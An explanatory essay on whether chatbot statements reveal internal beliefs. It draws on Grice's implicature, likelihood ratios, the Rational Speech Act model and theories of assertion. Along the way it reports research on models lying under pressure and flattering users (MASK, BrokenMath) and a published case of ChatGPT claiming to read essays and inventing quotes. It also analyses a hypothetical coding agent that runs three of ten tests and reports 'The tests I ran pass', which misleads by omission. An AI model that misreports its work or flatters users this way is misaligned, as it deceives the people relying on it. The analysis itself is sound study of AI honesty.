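# Whether what an AI system says reveals its internal states or beliefs

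## What it takes for a statement to reveal an internal state

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models that developers have trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. They answer in fluent sentences, often in the first person, and people tend to read the answers as reports of what the chatbot thinks, just as they would if a person had written them. If a chatbot tells a student "Your proof is correct," she will probably conclude that the model examined the proof and judged it sound.

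She may be right, but the model could have produced the same four words if it had registered an error on the fourth line, or if it had never reached a verdict. To tell these cases apart, she needs to know something about how the model produces words and to be clear about what would make those words evidence of its internal state.

### How a language model produces text

The model takes in text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. It converts each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of computations called layers. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes two operations at each layer. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that in the prompt "New Orleans is in" the numbers for "Orleans" take up information from "New". A small neural network then transforms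 each token's numbers separately. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. From the last layer's numbers for the last token, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, with "Louisiana" high and "aardvark" very low. The software picks a probable token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation on the longer text.

Training sets the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine what each layer does to its input. In the long first phase, pre-training, developers give the model the beginning of a passage, have it predict the next token, and adjust the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Post-training then rewards some kinds of answer over others. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes several answers to one prompt, people rate them, and training shifts the model towards the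 highly rated ones. Herrmann and Levinstein remark that such methods make models better at "telling users what they want to hear".

In this standard recipe, nobody checks a sentence against anything inside the model. Some sceptics conclude that there is nothing inside to check against, since the system only predicts sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein think this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but humans track the truth about many things because doing so helps. A model that has to predict mathematical text may likewise do better if it keeps track of which steps follow from which. This argument shows only that such states are possible, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that models may turn out to lack them.

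A belief, in the thin sense needed here, is a state of the model that represents something as true and guides what the model does. This leaves open whether the model has beliefs in the full human sense. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that even a thermostat plausibly represents one temperature and aims at another, and that one can say so without deciding whether it has a mind. He also separates standing attitudes, which a neural network would encode in its weights, from currently active ones, which it would encode in its activations. The model may store "Paris is the capital of France" in its weights. It has never seen this student's proof before, so if it has a view of the proof, that view must form in its activations as it processes her message.

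### From words to belief

When the student reads the reply and concludes that the model believes her proof is correct, she makes four inferences at once, without noticing. Any of them can fail while the others hold.

She has to work out what the sentence literally says in its context. "Your proof" must refer to a particular proof. If she sent two drafts and thinks the model's sentence is about the later one when it is about the earlier one, she has the wrong content from the start.

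Listeners infer what a speaker means from what the speaker says, and the meaning they infer often goes beyond the words. In the philosopher Paul Grice's classic account, they do this by assuming that the speaker is trying to be helpful. Suppose someone asks an AI system to check her proof, and it replies, "Your induction step is correct." If the induction step was the only part without a mistake, the reply would be true, but it could still mislead her, because she might well take it as approval of the whole proof.

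It also matters whether the speaker asserted anything. To assert something is to put it forward as true, and so to represent oneself as believing or knowing it. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, illustrate this with a puzzle that G. E. Moore raised in 1942. A speaker, Robin, says "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." If she is giving her view of the weather, this is absurd, even though both halves could be true, because asserting the first half represents her as having the belief she says she lacks in the second. If she is reading the first half off a worksheet and adding a comment, the same words make sense, because she isn't asserting that it is raining. A chatbot is in a similar position when it writes a scene in which a tutor tells a pupil "Your proof is correct."

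The last inference is from what the model asserts to what it believes, and it fails when the model is insincere. The model may assert that the proof is correct while representing it as flawed, perhaps because post-training rewarded encouragement. People who accuse a chatbot of lying are claiming that this inference fails, and the accusation makes sense only if the other three inferences hold.

### Accuracy, honesty and introspection

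Suppose the model did assert that the proof is correct. The student can still ask whether the proof is correct, whether the model believes it is, and whether the model can tell what it believes. These questions are about accuracy, honesty and introspection, respectively, and a good answer to one settles very little about the others.

Accuracy is agreement with the facts, and models vary a good deal in how accurately they grade proofs. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) reports that 20 frontier models fell short of expert agreement on olympiad proofs with planted errors. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the mathematics evaluation platform MathArena, GPT-5.4's marks for solutions to the six problems of the 2026 USA Math Olympiad were almost identical to the human ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, however, gave 66.1% to a set of solutions by Claude Opus 4.6 that human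 reviewers scored at 47.0%. That gap is not evidence that Gemini was insincere, since it may have missed the errors.

A model is honest when it asserts what it believes, whether or not the belief is true. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested honesty separately from accuracy. They first gave each model a prompt with some reason to say something false about a fact. Then they asked about the same fact several times in neutral terms, took a consistent answer as the model's belief, and counted a lie when the statement under pressure contradicted it. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Those models are old now, so their rates are weak evidence about current ones. Ren and colleagues complain that developers often use scores for factual knowledge as scores for honesty,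 and the opposite correlations are still a good reason not to.

In practice it is hard to tell which of the two has failed. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) gave ten models competition theorems altered to be false and asked for proofs. GPT-5, the best of the ten, "proved" the false theorem 29% of the time. A good part of this apparent flattery seems to go with inability to solve the problem. On the proof-style problems, GPT-5's rate was 21.5% when it could solve the original and 47.7% when it could not. A model that cannot see that a theorem is false is not lying when it claims a proof. Even the 21.5% is ambiguous, since a model that can prove the original may still fail to notice the alteration. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) addresses this difficulty by testing for deference only on facts that the model judges correctly.

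The user's opinion may also change the model's belief itself. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave four frontier models multiple-choice questions in which the user backed a wrong answer. The models were led to expect either that the user would see their reply or that only a private grader would. If the models had been saying something they didn't believe to please the user, the user's opinion should have influenced them less when only the grader would see the reply. Its influence stayed about the same. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot directly establish what a model "thinks", so this result is only suggestive. But if they are right, a student who writes "I think I've finally got it" may cause the model to represent her proof as correct, in which case its reply would be honest but useless to her as a check.

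Introspection concerns statements a model makes about itself, such as "I am fairly sure your proof is correct." The statement "Your proof is correct" is only about the proof, and a model's belief could produce it even if the model had no way to detect that belief. A self-report counts as introspection only if it is accurate because the reported state caused it through a process inside the model. A model that says "I find long combinatorial arguments hard to check" may be right merely because it is repeating a claim about language models in general from its training text. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites mixed evidence on self-reports. Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that models can often estimate how likely their own answers are to be correct, while Freedman and Toni found in 2025 that models' reported confidence breaks basic axioms of probability.

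### The likelihood-ratio test

How far, then, should "Your proof is correct" move the student towards thinking that the model represents the proof as correct? She needs two numbers: how often the model would say this if it did represent the proof as correct, and how often it would say it if it did not. A statement is evidence of a state only so far as the model would have spoken differently without that state. In the form of a rule:

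odds after the statement = odds before it × (probability of the statement given the state ÷ probability of the statement without the state)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Zheng and colleagues' ideal listener follows the same rule, weighting each state the speaker might be in by its prior probability times the probability that a speaker in that state would choose those words.

Suppose the model says "Your proof is correct" 95% of the time when it represents the proof as correct, and 60% of the time when it does not. The ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.60, or about 1.58. If the student began at even odds that the model represents her proof as correct, the odds are now 1.58 to 1, a probability of about 61%, so she has learned very little. If the 60% were 5% instead, the ratio would be 19 and the probability would rise to 95%.

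The two cases differ only in what the model says when the state is absent. Someone who tested both models only on proofs the models regard as correct would see each model call the proof correct 95 times in 100, and could not tell the two apart.

The flattering model's criticism is much stronger evidence of its internal state than its praise is. Suppose it always gives one verdict or the other, and says "Your proof has an error" 5% of the time when it represents the proof as correct and 40% of the time when it does not. The criticism is then eight times as likely when the model does not represent the proof as correct. If the two states were equally likely beforehand, hearing the criticism raises the probability of that state from 50% to about 89%.

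The starting odds matter too. Suppose the student puts the chance at only 10% because the proof claims to settle a famous conjecture in two pages. Praise from the flattering model then raises it to 15%, while praise from the other model raises it to 68%.

If she asks the flattering model the same question ten times, its answers will almost certainly not be independent given its state, because whatever led it to praise a proof it did not represent as correct (her hopeful tone, say) will still be there each time. If the answers were independent, ten yeses would multiply to a likelihood ratio of nearly 100. Varying the question helps more than repeating it.

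A failure at any step in the chain raises the second number. A model may say the words without the belief because it is playing a tutor, because it is referring to the other draft, or because praise earned high ratings, and the 60% includes all of these cases. The ratio therefore depends on the situation as well as the model. A request to "find the mistake in this" may yield a very different ratio from a request to confirm that all is well.

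The same calculation works for whether a claim is true instead of whether the model believes it. Researchers can measure this ratio because they can plant the errors themselves. Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *Euston*, showed a small open model 200 true mathematical statements and 200 corrupted ones. Its verdict of "false" had a likelihood ratio of 0.99, so it carried almost no information. After they trained the model on matched pairs of true and false statements, the ratio was 1.53, close to the invented flatterer's, and the model rejected 51.5% of the true statements. The paper is a technical report on the team's own product, and results from a small model don't show how the best models would perform.

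For larger models, *Beyond Benchmarks* provides enough data to calculate at least an upper limit on how strongly a model's claim to have proved a statement supports that statement's truth. MathArena asks models to prove research-level statements that its staff have made false, and scores how often a model declines to claim a proof. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 71.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 4.5%, so Opus 4.6 claimed a proof for 95.5% of the false statements. Even if it claimed a proof for every true statement as well, the ratio of its claim rate on true statements to its rate on false ones would be about 1.05, and its claim would raise a reader's probability that a statement is true from 50% to 51%. For GPT-5.5, the ratio could be at most about 3.5, which would raise that probability from 50% to 78%.

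No such answer key exists for belief. To estimate the 60% in the student's case, someone would have to collect occasions on which the model did not represent a proof as correct, without using the model's own verdict to identify them. Researchers could look for these occasions in the model's activations with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property such as truth from them. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) gives some reason to look there, because when a model checks a solution step by step, its leaning towards accepting or rejecting a step may be present in the activations before it writes any of its assessment.

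The rest of a model's behaviour can also be evidence of whether a statement reflects an internal state. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat belief as a hidden number that each answer reflects only noisily. They asked models 16 differently framed questions about each of 500 cases in three fields, one of which was deciding whether to test a patient for kidney disease. They then inferred the number from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time, but they were much less accurate for weaker models. The capable models' stated probabilities were fairly good measures of the hidden number, so in that setting their statements carried information about a state that was also reflected in their decisions. The student's case is harder because she has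 let the model know which answer she is hoping for.

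## Working out what was said and what was implied

When the model told the student "Your induction step is correct", she may well have taken this to mean that her whole proof was fine. Grice explained in detail how a hearer infers what a speaker implies from what the speaker says.

### Meaning something by a sentence

Grice begins his 1957 paper *Meaning* by rejecting a causal theory that he takes roughly from C. L. Stevenson. On this theory, a sentence means something if an attitude in the speaker tends to produce it and it tends to produce an attitude in the hearer. Someone who applies the likelihood-ratio test treats sentences in much the same way, as symptoms of a state. Grice objects that many symptoms are not messages. A man who puts on a tailcoat is probably going to a dance, and people who see him will conclude that he is, but he hasn't told anyone so.

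On Grice's final account, which *Grice on Meaning* lays out in stages, a speaker who means something intends the audience to believe it, to recognise that intention, and to believe it because they recognise the intention. Intending to produce a belief isn't enough. Someone might drop a rival's handkerchief at a murder scene so that the detective suspects the rival, but the handkerchief doesn't mean that the rival did it, because the plan works only if the detective never notices the intention. Being open about the intention isn't enough either. When Herod shows Salome the head of John the Baptist, he openly wants her to know that John is dead, but she would believe it whatever he wanted, since she can see the head.

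It is an open question whether a language model has the elaborate intentions Grice describes. Its sentences can be evidence without them, just as a tailcoat can be evidence that its wearer is going to a dance even if he doesn't mean to tell anyone. But people believe a chatbot because they take it to be telling them something, and the rest of Grice's account describes what hearers infer once they do that.

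### The cooperative principle and the maxims

Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, observes that talk is usually a joint effort with a purpose that both sides accept. His cooperative principle tells speakers to contribute what that purpose requires at the stage the conversation has reached. He fills this in with maxims under four headings:

- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more. (Grice has doubts about "no more".)
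- Quality: don't say what you believe to be false, or what you lack adequate evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: avoid obscurity and ambiguity, be brief, be orderly.

Grice thinks the same expectations govern other kinds of cooperation. If someone is helping to mend a car and the job needs four screws, the owner expects to be handed four, not two or six. The maxim of quality is special because the other maxims seem to matter only once the hearer can assume that the speaker isn't saying things he believes are false.

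Speakers fall short of the maxims in several ways, and hearers draw different conclusions from each. A speaker may opt out openly ("my lips are sealed"). He may face a clash between two maxims, as when he is asked where a friend lives and answers "Somewhere in the South of France". This is less than the questioner needs, and she infers that he doesn't know the town, since naming one would mean saying something without evidence. He may also flout a maxim, breaking it so blatantly that he can't be hoping to hide it. Grice's example is a teacher's reference for a philosophy job that mentions only the candidate's excellent English and regular attendance. The teacher plainly knows more and knows that the reader wants more, so the reader concludes that he thinks the candidate is no good at philosophy. Lastly, a speaker may violate a maxim quietly, which is liable to mislead the hearer.

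The reader of that reference infers an implicature, which is something a speaker conveys beyond what he says. According to Grice, the hearer must be able to reason her way to it from the words, the context and the assumption that the speaker is cooperating, even if in practice she just sees it. The speaker must also be able to cancel it. The teacher could have added "I leave his philosophy, which is superb, to my colleague's letter" without contradicting himself. Because an implicature is not part of what the speaker says, it can be false even when what he says is true.

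### A test report, step by step

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent, an AI system that edits and runs software on its own, to fix a bug and check that nothing else has broken. The project has ten tests. The agent runs three, all of which pass, and reports, "The tests I ran pass." The developer accepts the change.

Spelled out, her reasoning might go like this:

1. The agent has said that every test it ran passed. It hasn't said how many it ran.
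2. It knows why I asked. I need to decide whether to accept the change, and for that I need all ten results.
3. It is cooperating, so it has told me what I need for that decision.
4. It knows which tests exist and which of them it ran.
5. So if it had skipped any, it would have known this and told me.
6. It mentioned no skipped tests, so it ran all ten, and all ten pass.

Grice's general pattern adds that the speaker knows the hearer can work this out and has done nothing to stop her.

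Her inference depends on what she assumes about the agent's knowledge and cooperation. If the other seven tests are in a folder the agent never found, its silence shows only that it knows of no others. If the agent isn't trying to give her what she needs, she can't infer anything from its silence and is left with the literal content of what it said, which is consistent with it having run only one test.

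The conclusion that all ten tests pass meets the cancelling test, because the agent could say "The tests I ran pass, but I ran only three of the ten" without contradicting itself. "All ten tests pass, but two of them fail" is a contradiction. So the developer inferred that all ten pass, and the agent never said it. If the agent knew that it had skipped seven, its report was a misleading truth, meaning that it was literally true but had a false implicature. In Grice's terms, the agent quietly violated the maxim of Quantity.

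Grice counts something as an implicature only if the speaker thinks the hearer can work it out. So an agent that produced the sentence without representing anything about the developer's reasoning would, strictly speaking, have implicated nothing, even though the developer would still have accepted the change.

### Is misleading different from lying?

Kasmirli's *Conversational implicature* opens with a well-known legal case. At a bankruptcy hearing, a lawyer asked the film producer Samuel Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston replied that his company had had one for about six months. He had also had a personal account, which he didn't mention. In 1973 the US Supreme Court overturned his perjury conviction because his answer was literally true and the lawyer should have pressed him.

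Philosophers disagree about whether the difference between lying and misleading matters morally. Jennifer Saul, in a 2012 book on the subject, accepts the distinction but denies that misleading is generally better. The developer's software is just as broken whether the agent lied or misled. A traditional defence of misleading is that the hearer drew the false conclusion herself and so shares the blame. That seems weak here, since a developer who never drew conclusions from what the agent implied could hardly use it. Jonathan Webber gave a better argument in 2013. He argued that a liar damages his credibility in both what he says and what he implies, while someone who misleads with truths damages only his credibility in what he implies, so his hearers can still rely on what he says.

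Even if Saul is right about the ethics, Webber's point matters to anyone who treats statements as evidence. If an agent misleads but never lies, the developer can ask "Did you run all ten?" and trust the answer, whereas an agent that lies may answer falsely.

Honesty benchmarks such as MASK also miss statements that are true but misleading. The agent believes that the tests it ran passed, so its report wouldn't count as a lie.

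A similar problem comes up in a debate about the word "information". Grice remarked late in his career that false information isn't information at all, and *False Information* counts him among those who reserve the word for truths. Søe, in *A Floridian dilemma*, argues that the dispute is mostly about a label, but that using the label this way has odd results. Police ask a bank robber whether he knows where the robber is, and he answers, "He is not far away." Because the answer is true, it counts as information under this definition, even though it misleads them. An officer who believes him and repeats the sentence then misleads a colleague without meaning to. Søe calls the robber's statement true disinformation and the officer's true misinformation, and thinks that being misleading matters more than being false. A developer who forwards the agent's report to her manager is in the officer's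 position. The agent may be too, if it didn't intend to mislead anyone.

### Mistake, deception or irony

A hearer who notices that a speaker has said something false has to decide whether the speaker is mistaken, is trying to deceive her, or is openly flouting the maxim of Quality to convey something else. In the 1990s, researchers building dialogue programs worked out a way to decide based on what the hearer thinks the speaker believes.

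Suppose the agent reports "All ten tests pass", but the developer has seen two of them fail. She should treat the report as a mistake if she thinks the agent believes it, and suspect deception if she thinks the agent knows about the two failures. To recognise irony, she has to consider a further layer of belief. Suppose the program has just crashed in front of both of them and the agent writes, "Well, that went perfectly." She thinks the agent knows it went badly, and that the agent realises she thinks this. A speaker who realises this can't expect to deceive her, so she looks for another meaning.

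These rules are for statements that are literally false, but the developer can ask the same questions about a false implicature, such as whether the agent believed it had run all ten tests. Often she will have no independent evidence of what the agent believed, and then the method can't distinguish a mistake from a deception. A log of the agent's commands would help by showing that it ran three tests, but not whether it was keeping track of that when it wrote the report. The rules also apply to one statement at a time, so they can miss a deception that the agent began setting up several turns earlier.

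### The Rational Speech Act model

Grice's reasoning can look like something a clever reader makes up afterwards. The Rational Speech Act model turns it into arithmetic. Unger and Buschmeier (2025), in *Conversational Implicatures*, describe it as a way of putting broadly Gricean accounts into Bayesian terms. It has a literal listener, a speaker who chooses words with that listener in mind, and a pragmatic listener who reasons about the speaker:

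Literal listener: L₀(state | words) ∝ truth of the words in that state × P(state)

Speaker: S(words | state) ∝ exp(α × [log L₀(state | words) − cost of the words])

Pragmatic listener: L₁(state | words) ∝ S(words | state) × P(state)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so one calculates the right-hand side for every option and then scales the results to add up to 1. Truth counts as 1 and falsehood as 0, and α sets how strongly the speaker prefers informative words. With α at 1 and no costs, the speaker chooses words in proportion to the probability that the literal listener would assign to the true state after hearing them.

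Suppose a speaker has marked a set of exams and can say either "Some students passed" or "All students passed". The listener starts out thinking it equally likely that all of them passed and that only some did. "Some" is logically true in both cases, so a literal listener who hears it still gives each a probability of 1/2. Hearing "all" would make him certain that every student passed.

If only some passed, the speaker has to say "some", since "all" is false. If all passed, she gives "some" a weight of 1/2 and "all" a weight of 1, so she says "some" a third of the time. A pragmatic listener who hears "some" knows that she would say it with probability 1 if not all passed and 1/3 if all did. His probability for "not all" is 1 ÷ (1 + 1/3), or 3/4. A speaker with a stronger preference for informative words would raise it, to 5/6 when α is 2.

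If the speaker always chooses the weaker word, she says "some" with probability 1 in both cases. The listener's probability for "not all" is then 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 1/2, the same as before she spoke. The word still has its literal meaning, but he no longer learns anything about the results from it.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to infer a model's confidence from its hedges. When a careful colleague says that a fix "may" fail on large files, we infer that she has some doubt about it, because otherwise she would have left out the "may". If post-training has rewarded caution so heavily that a model writes "may" whatever its state, the word is not evidence of doubt. A user who interprets it as he would his colleague's "may" will still raise his probability that the model has doubts to about 3/4, when it should stay at 1/2. Hedging by reflex only some of the time weakens the inference less.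 A speaker who says "some" by reflex half the time, and otherwise chooses as before, says it two-thirds of the time when everyone passed, so a listener who hears it should put the probability that not everyone passed at 60%. Her "all" would still be excellent evidence that everyone passed, because she says it only when it is true.

### Which alternatives does the hearer consider?

The same arithmetic raises a problem for the developer's inference, because the agent wrote "The tests I ran pass" when "The tests pass" is shorter. In an example from Grice, a reviewer writes that a singer "produced a series of sounds" corresponding closely to the score of a song. The reader asks why the reviewer avoided "sang" and concludes that the performance was dreadful. By the same reasoning, the developer should infer from "I ran" that there were tests the agent didn't run.

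Which inference the model supports depends on what else she thinks the agent might have written. Suppose she starts at even odds between its having run all ten tests and its having run three, with every test it ran passing. With α at 1 and no costs, the results are:

| What she thinks the agent could have written instead | Probability that it ran all ten |
|---|---|
| "I ran all ten tests and they pass" | 1/4 |
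| "I ran three of the ten tests and they pass" | 3/4 |
| Either of these | 1/2 |

In effect, the developer who accepted the change considered only that the agent hadn't made the admission. A warier developer would have noticed that it also hadn't claimed to have run all ten. Neither developer's arithmetic is wrong, and the equations don't determine which alternatives the first should have considered. The middle row is especially unsafe when the agent has a reason to avoid admissions.

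Relevance theory, Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's rival to Grice's account, gives some idea of which reading the developer will reach. It holds that hearers try interpretations in the order they come to mind and stop at the first one that is as useful as they expected for the effort it took. In Unger and Buschmeier's example, Peter offers Mary coffee and she says that she doesn't want energizing drinks at this time of day. Because he has just asked about coffee, he readily supplies the premise that coffee is an energizing drink and takes her answer as a no. He could also infer that she doesn't want cola, but she has conveyed that more weakly. The developer asked whether anything had broken, so "nothing has broken" is probably the first reading to occur to her. If it satisfies her, she may never wonder about "I ran".

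### What a model learns from what people leave out

People wrote most of a model's training text under roughly these pressures: they wanted to inform someone and didn't want to waste words. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, asked what a model could learn about meaning from such text alone. Their Gricean speaker generalises the one in the Rational Speech Act model:

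p(text | beliefs) ∝ exp(α × information in the text − cost of the text)

In this model, the information in a text is how much it raises the log-probability a listener assigns to the world being as the speaker believes it to be. A sentence is assumed to carry no information if the listener could already infer it. After "Ann has at least three cats", saying "Ann has at least two cats" takes effort and adds no information, so the speaker rarely says it.

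They prove that this habit leaves an exact trace. A sentence x entails a sentence y, meaning that y is true whenever x is, if and only if

p(x, then y) ÷ p(x, then stop) = p(y, then y) ÷ p(y, then stop)

The right-hand side compares the probability of repeating y with the probability of stopping after saying it once. Repeating y adds no information, so this ratio depends only on the effort of saying y. If x entails y, saying y after x also adds no information, so the left-hand side has the same value. A model that had learned these probabilities perfectly would therefore contain the facts about entailment, even though it was trained only on text.

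Real training data falls far short of this ideal. Merrill and colleagues estimate that testing entailment between four-word sentences by counting sentences in a corpus would require about 10¹⁰ sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data. Ten-word sentences would require about 10¹⁷. A trained model might do better than counting because it can generalise. In a toy language with seven possible utterances, results from even a very simple model, which predicts each item from the two before it, separated entailed pairs from the others better than chance.

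In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) then tried a similar test on real models and natural sentences. The test detected entailment well above chance across many datasets, but in the opposite direction to the one the theory predicted. They trace this to the theory's assumption that speakers avoid redundancy, since people do repeat themselves and spell out what follows from what they have just said. Models do still seem to pick up something about meaning from how people inform one another.

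A programmer who writes "tests pass" to her colleagues has probably run all the tests, and she doesn't say how many she ran because everyone would assume it was all of them. Her knowledge justifies the omission. A model trained on thousands of such notes can learn to leave out the number too, but nothing in next-word prediction ensures that it has run the tests. The training text also isn't labelled with its writers' beliefs. In the 2022 paper's formal setup, the model learns an average over everyone who might have written a passage, and the paper's examples are a Viking hero and a Reddit user reviewing a coffee maker.

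### How well models interpret implicatures

A model that can follow an implicature might foresee what the developer will conclude from its reports, while the misleading reports of one that can't are presumably accidents. Early evidence mostly showed models failing to follow implicatures. *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022) tested models on short exchanges. In one, Esther asks Juan whether he can come to her party on Friday, and he says "I have to work". For most models, the researchers counted the response as correct if the model gave "which means no" a higher probability than "which means yes". Across 600 such exchanges, people averaged 86.2%, where guessing would give 50%.

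Models with only pre-training did little better than guessing. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 57.7% and the best model in that group scored 61.0%. Several OpenAI models post-trained on individually written instructions scored between 70 and 73%. GPT-4, added in a later version of the paper, scored about 82%, and it reached human level when prompted to reason before answering. So the ability to recognize that "I have to work" means no seems to have come largely from post-training, which can also teach a model to hedge automatically. These models are old, and their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

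More recent work suggests that language models are better at some parts of pragmatic inference than others. Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026), in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning*, built programs in which language models do some steps of a Gricean inference and fixed rules do the rest. In the part on conversational implicature, language models propose what the speaker might have meant and judge which maxim the speaker may have violated and how likely that is. The programs were accurate overall and often beat simpler baselines. The language models were reliable at proposing suitable alternatives, the step that the equations leave to the hearer. They were weaker at judging theoretical quantities than at giving intuitive verdicts. A model, like most people who haven't studied Grice, may therefore arrive at the right reading without being a good guide to why it is right.

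Both studies test how models interpret other speakers' remarks. An agent writing a test report has to predict how the developer will interpret what it writes. Skill at interpreting others' remarks is only indirect evidence that a model can do this.

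## Deciding whether the output is an assertion, and whose

The developer took "The tests I ran pass" as the agent's own claim about its work. If she had asked the agent to draft a sample report for a training manual, it could have written the same sentence with the same meaning, but nobody would have been asserting it, and she would have learned nothing about her ten tests.

In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) give the example of someone who says "N'djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone. She understands the sentence and it is true, but she hasn't claimed anything, so she hasn't represented herself as believing it, as someone asserting it would.

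We can blame a liar, but not an actor who says the same words, because the liar represents herself as believing them. An asserter also commits herself to the truth of what she says, which *Commitment and Obligation in Speech Act Theory* explains as an obligation to ensure that it is true. Hearers expect her to defend the claim if challenged, and to withdraw it if it turns out to have no support.

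### When may a speaker assert something?

Philosophers have proposed several norms. On the belief norm, a speaker should assert only what she believes. The justification norm tells her to assert only what she has proper justification for, the truth norm only what is true, and the knowledge norm only what she knows. Suppose three teachers each tell a pupil "Your proof is correct":

| The teacher's position | Belief norm | Justification norm | Truth norm | Knowledge norm |
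|---|---|---|---|---|
| She has only a hunch that the proof is correct, and it is | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| She has checked every step of a correct proof but can't bring herself to believe it | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| She has checked it carefully and believes it, but missed a subtle error | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Zheng and colleagues describe a case similar to that of the teacher who can't believe a proof she has checked, though theirs may seem less far-fetched. A visitor to a glass skywalk has seen the inspection results and crossed it safely many times, yet she steps back and still expects the glass to give way. The justification norm allows her to say that the skywalk is safe.

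A hearer who knows that a speaker is following the rule for assertion can conclude that she believes what she says only if that rule is the belief norm or the knowledge norm. This could matter for a chatbot that a company has trained to answer from documents. Suppose the documents give a refund period of 30 days, while the model's weights store 14 days from an old web page. The documents support the answer "30 days" well, but it may not match anything the model believes.

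### Do the words mean anything?

An output can't be an assertion unless it says something. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that language models' outputs don't say anything, because words have literal meanings on a particular occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and language models don't have them.

In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example, Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window." She thinks it is the animal, but everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Her hearers naturally take her to be talking about the equipment, yet Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would judge that she said something false. If so, her intention helped to determine what "bat" meant. They extend the point to language in general. A string of letters has no meaning by itself, and any number of conventions could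 govern it, so something has to determine which convention applies. When Sita says "There is something in the boot", she may be talking about footwear or a car, depending on whether she intends to speak Canadian or British English. If a model has no intentions, nothing determines which convention applies to its words.

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, present the dispute as three claims that can't all be true: chatbot output is meaningful, output is meaningful only if it is produced with communicative intentions, and chatbots have no such intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the first claim. Cappelen and Dever accept that the output is meaningful, and hold that ChatGPT has the mental states of a full linguistic agent. Stone and Stojnić argue from human speech that meaning doesn't require communicative intentions.

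What a speaker says can differ from what they intended to say. For example, a doctor points at Room 9, looks at his watch and tells a nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." He doesn't know that the patients have swapped rooms or that his watch has stopped. A nurse who treats the wrong patient at the wrong time can fairly claim to have followed his instructions, although he didn't intend that. Similarly, someone who means to say "tennis racket" but says "tennis bat" by a slip of the tongue has still said the word "bat".

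Stone and Stojnić hold that a word's identity comes from the item in the speaker's mental lexicon that produced it and from that item's history of use. They can therefore accept the verdict on Sita, since the item that produced her word was presumably the one for the animal. They see a counterpart in language models, where training separates the tennis word "racket" from the word for a noise. It does this by pushing the internal numbers for "racket" in one direction when words such as "serve" and "fault" appear nearby.

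Those who think chatbot outputs have meaning seem to have the better of the argument, because even critics of chatbots need the outputs to mean something. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg published a conversation in which she asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It said it would judge them by reading them, and it called one "a stunning piece". When she asked whether it was actually reading them, it answered that it was, "every word", and quoted lines she had never written. The obvious complaint is that these replies were false, which they could be only if they meant something.

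Stone and Stojnić set aside whether a chatbot itself means anything by its sentences. On their account, "Your proof is correct" can be true or false even if no one has claimed it.

### Can a chatbot assert?

Williams and Bayne think we should take seriously the case that chatbots make assertions. Developers tune chatbots to be informative, and people use them because they often are. Chatbots also seem to use language in different ways, such as asking, warning, quoting and pretending. We complain of "hallucination" when a chatbot invents a fact in an answer, but not when it invents one in a short story. And unlike a clock, a chatbot can give reasons for its claims and retract them when challenged.

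Williams and Bayne collect several objections to the view that chatbots make assertions: a chatbot doesn't understand its words, lacks beliefs and intentions, or can't reason about what its hearer thinks. They also discuss the objection that assertion is a practice with rules that don't apply to chatbots.

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, turn this last objection into a test. A system can assert only if its outputs have a descriptive function, roughly that of being true or informative, and only if those who deal with it can sanction it. A model that has only been pre-trained fails the first condition, because the function of its outputs is to be probable text. A model fine-tuned for correctness may pass.

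As Williams and Bayne summarise the account, a speaker is open to sanction only if hearers keep track of its credibility, it is sensitive to their doing so, and losing credibility is bad for it. People can keep track of a chatbot's reliability, and human ratings in post-training may make it sensitive to their judgements. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that today's chatbots are conscious or care about anything, and so little reason to think that losing credibility is bad for them. They compare chatbots to a thermometer that recalibrates itself after people press its complaints button enough times. The thermometer is sensitive to its record, but pressing the button doesn't punish it, and it doesn't seem to assert the temperature.

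The thermometer is a convincing example of something that doesn't assert. But for a hearer who only wants evidence, the button is useful whether or not the thermometer minds. A real interest in credibility might also make a speaker careful in situations where nobody has corrected it before.

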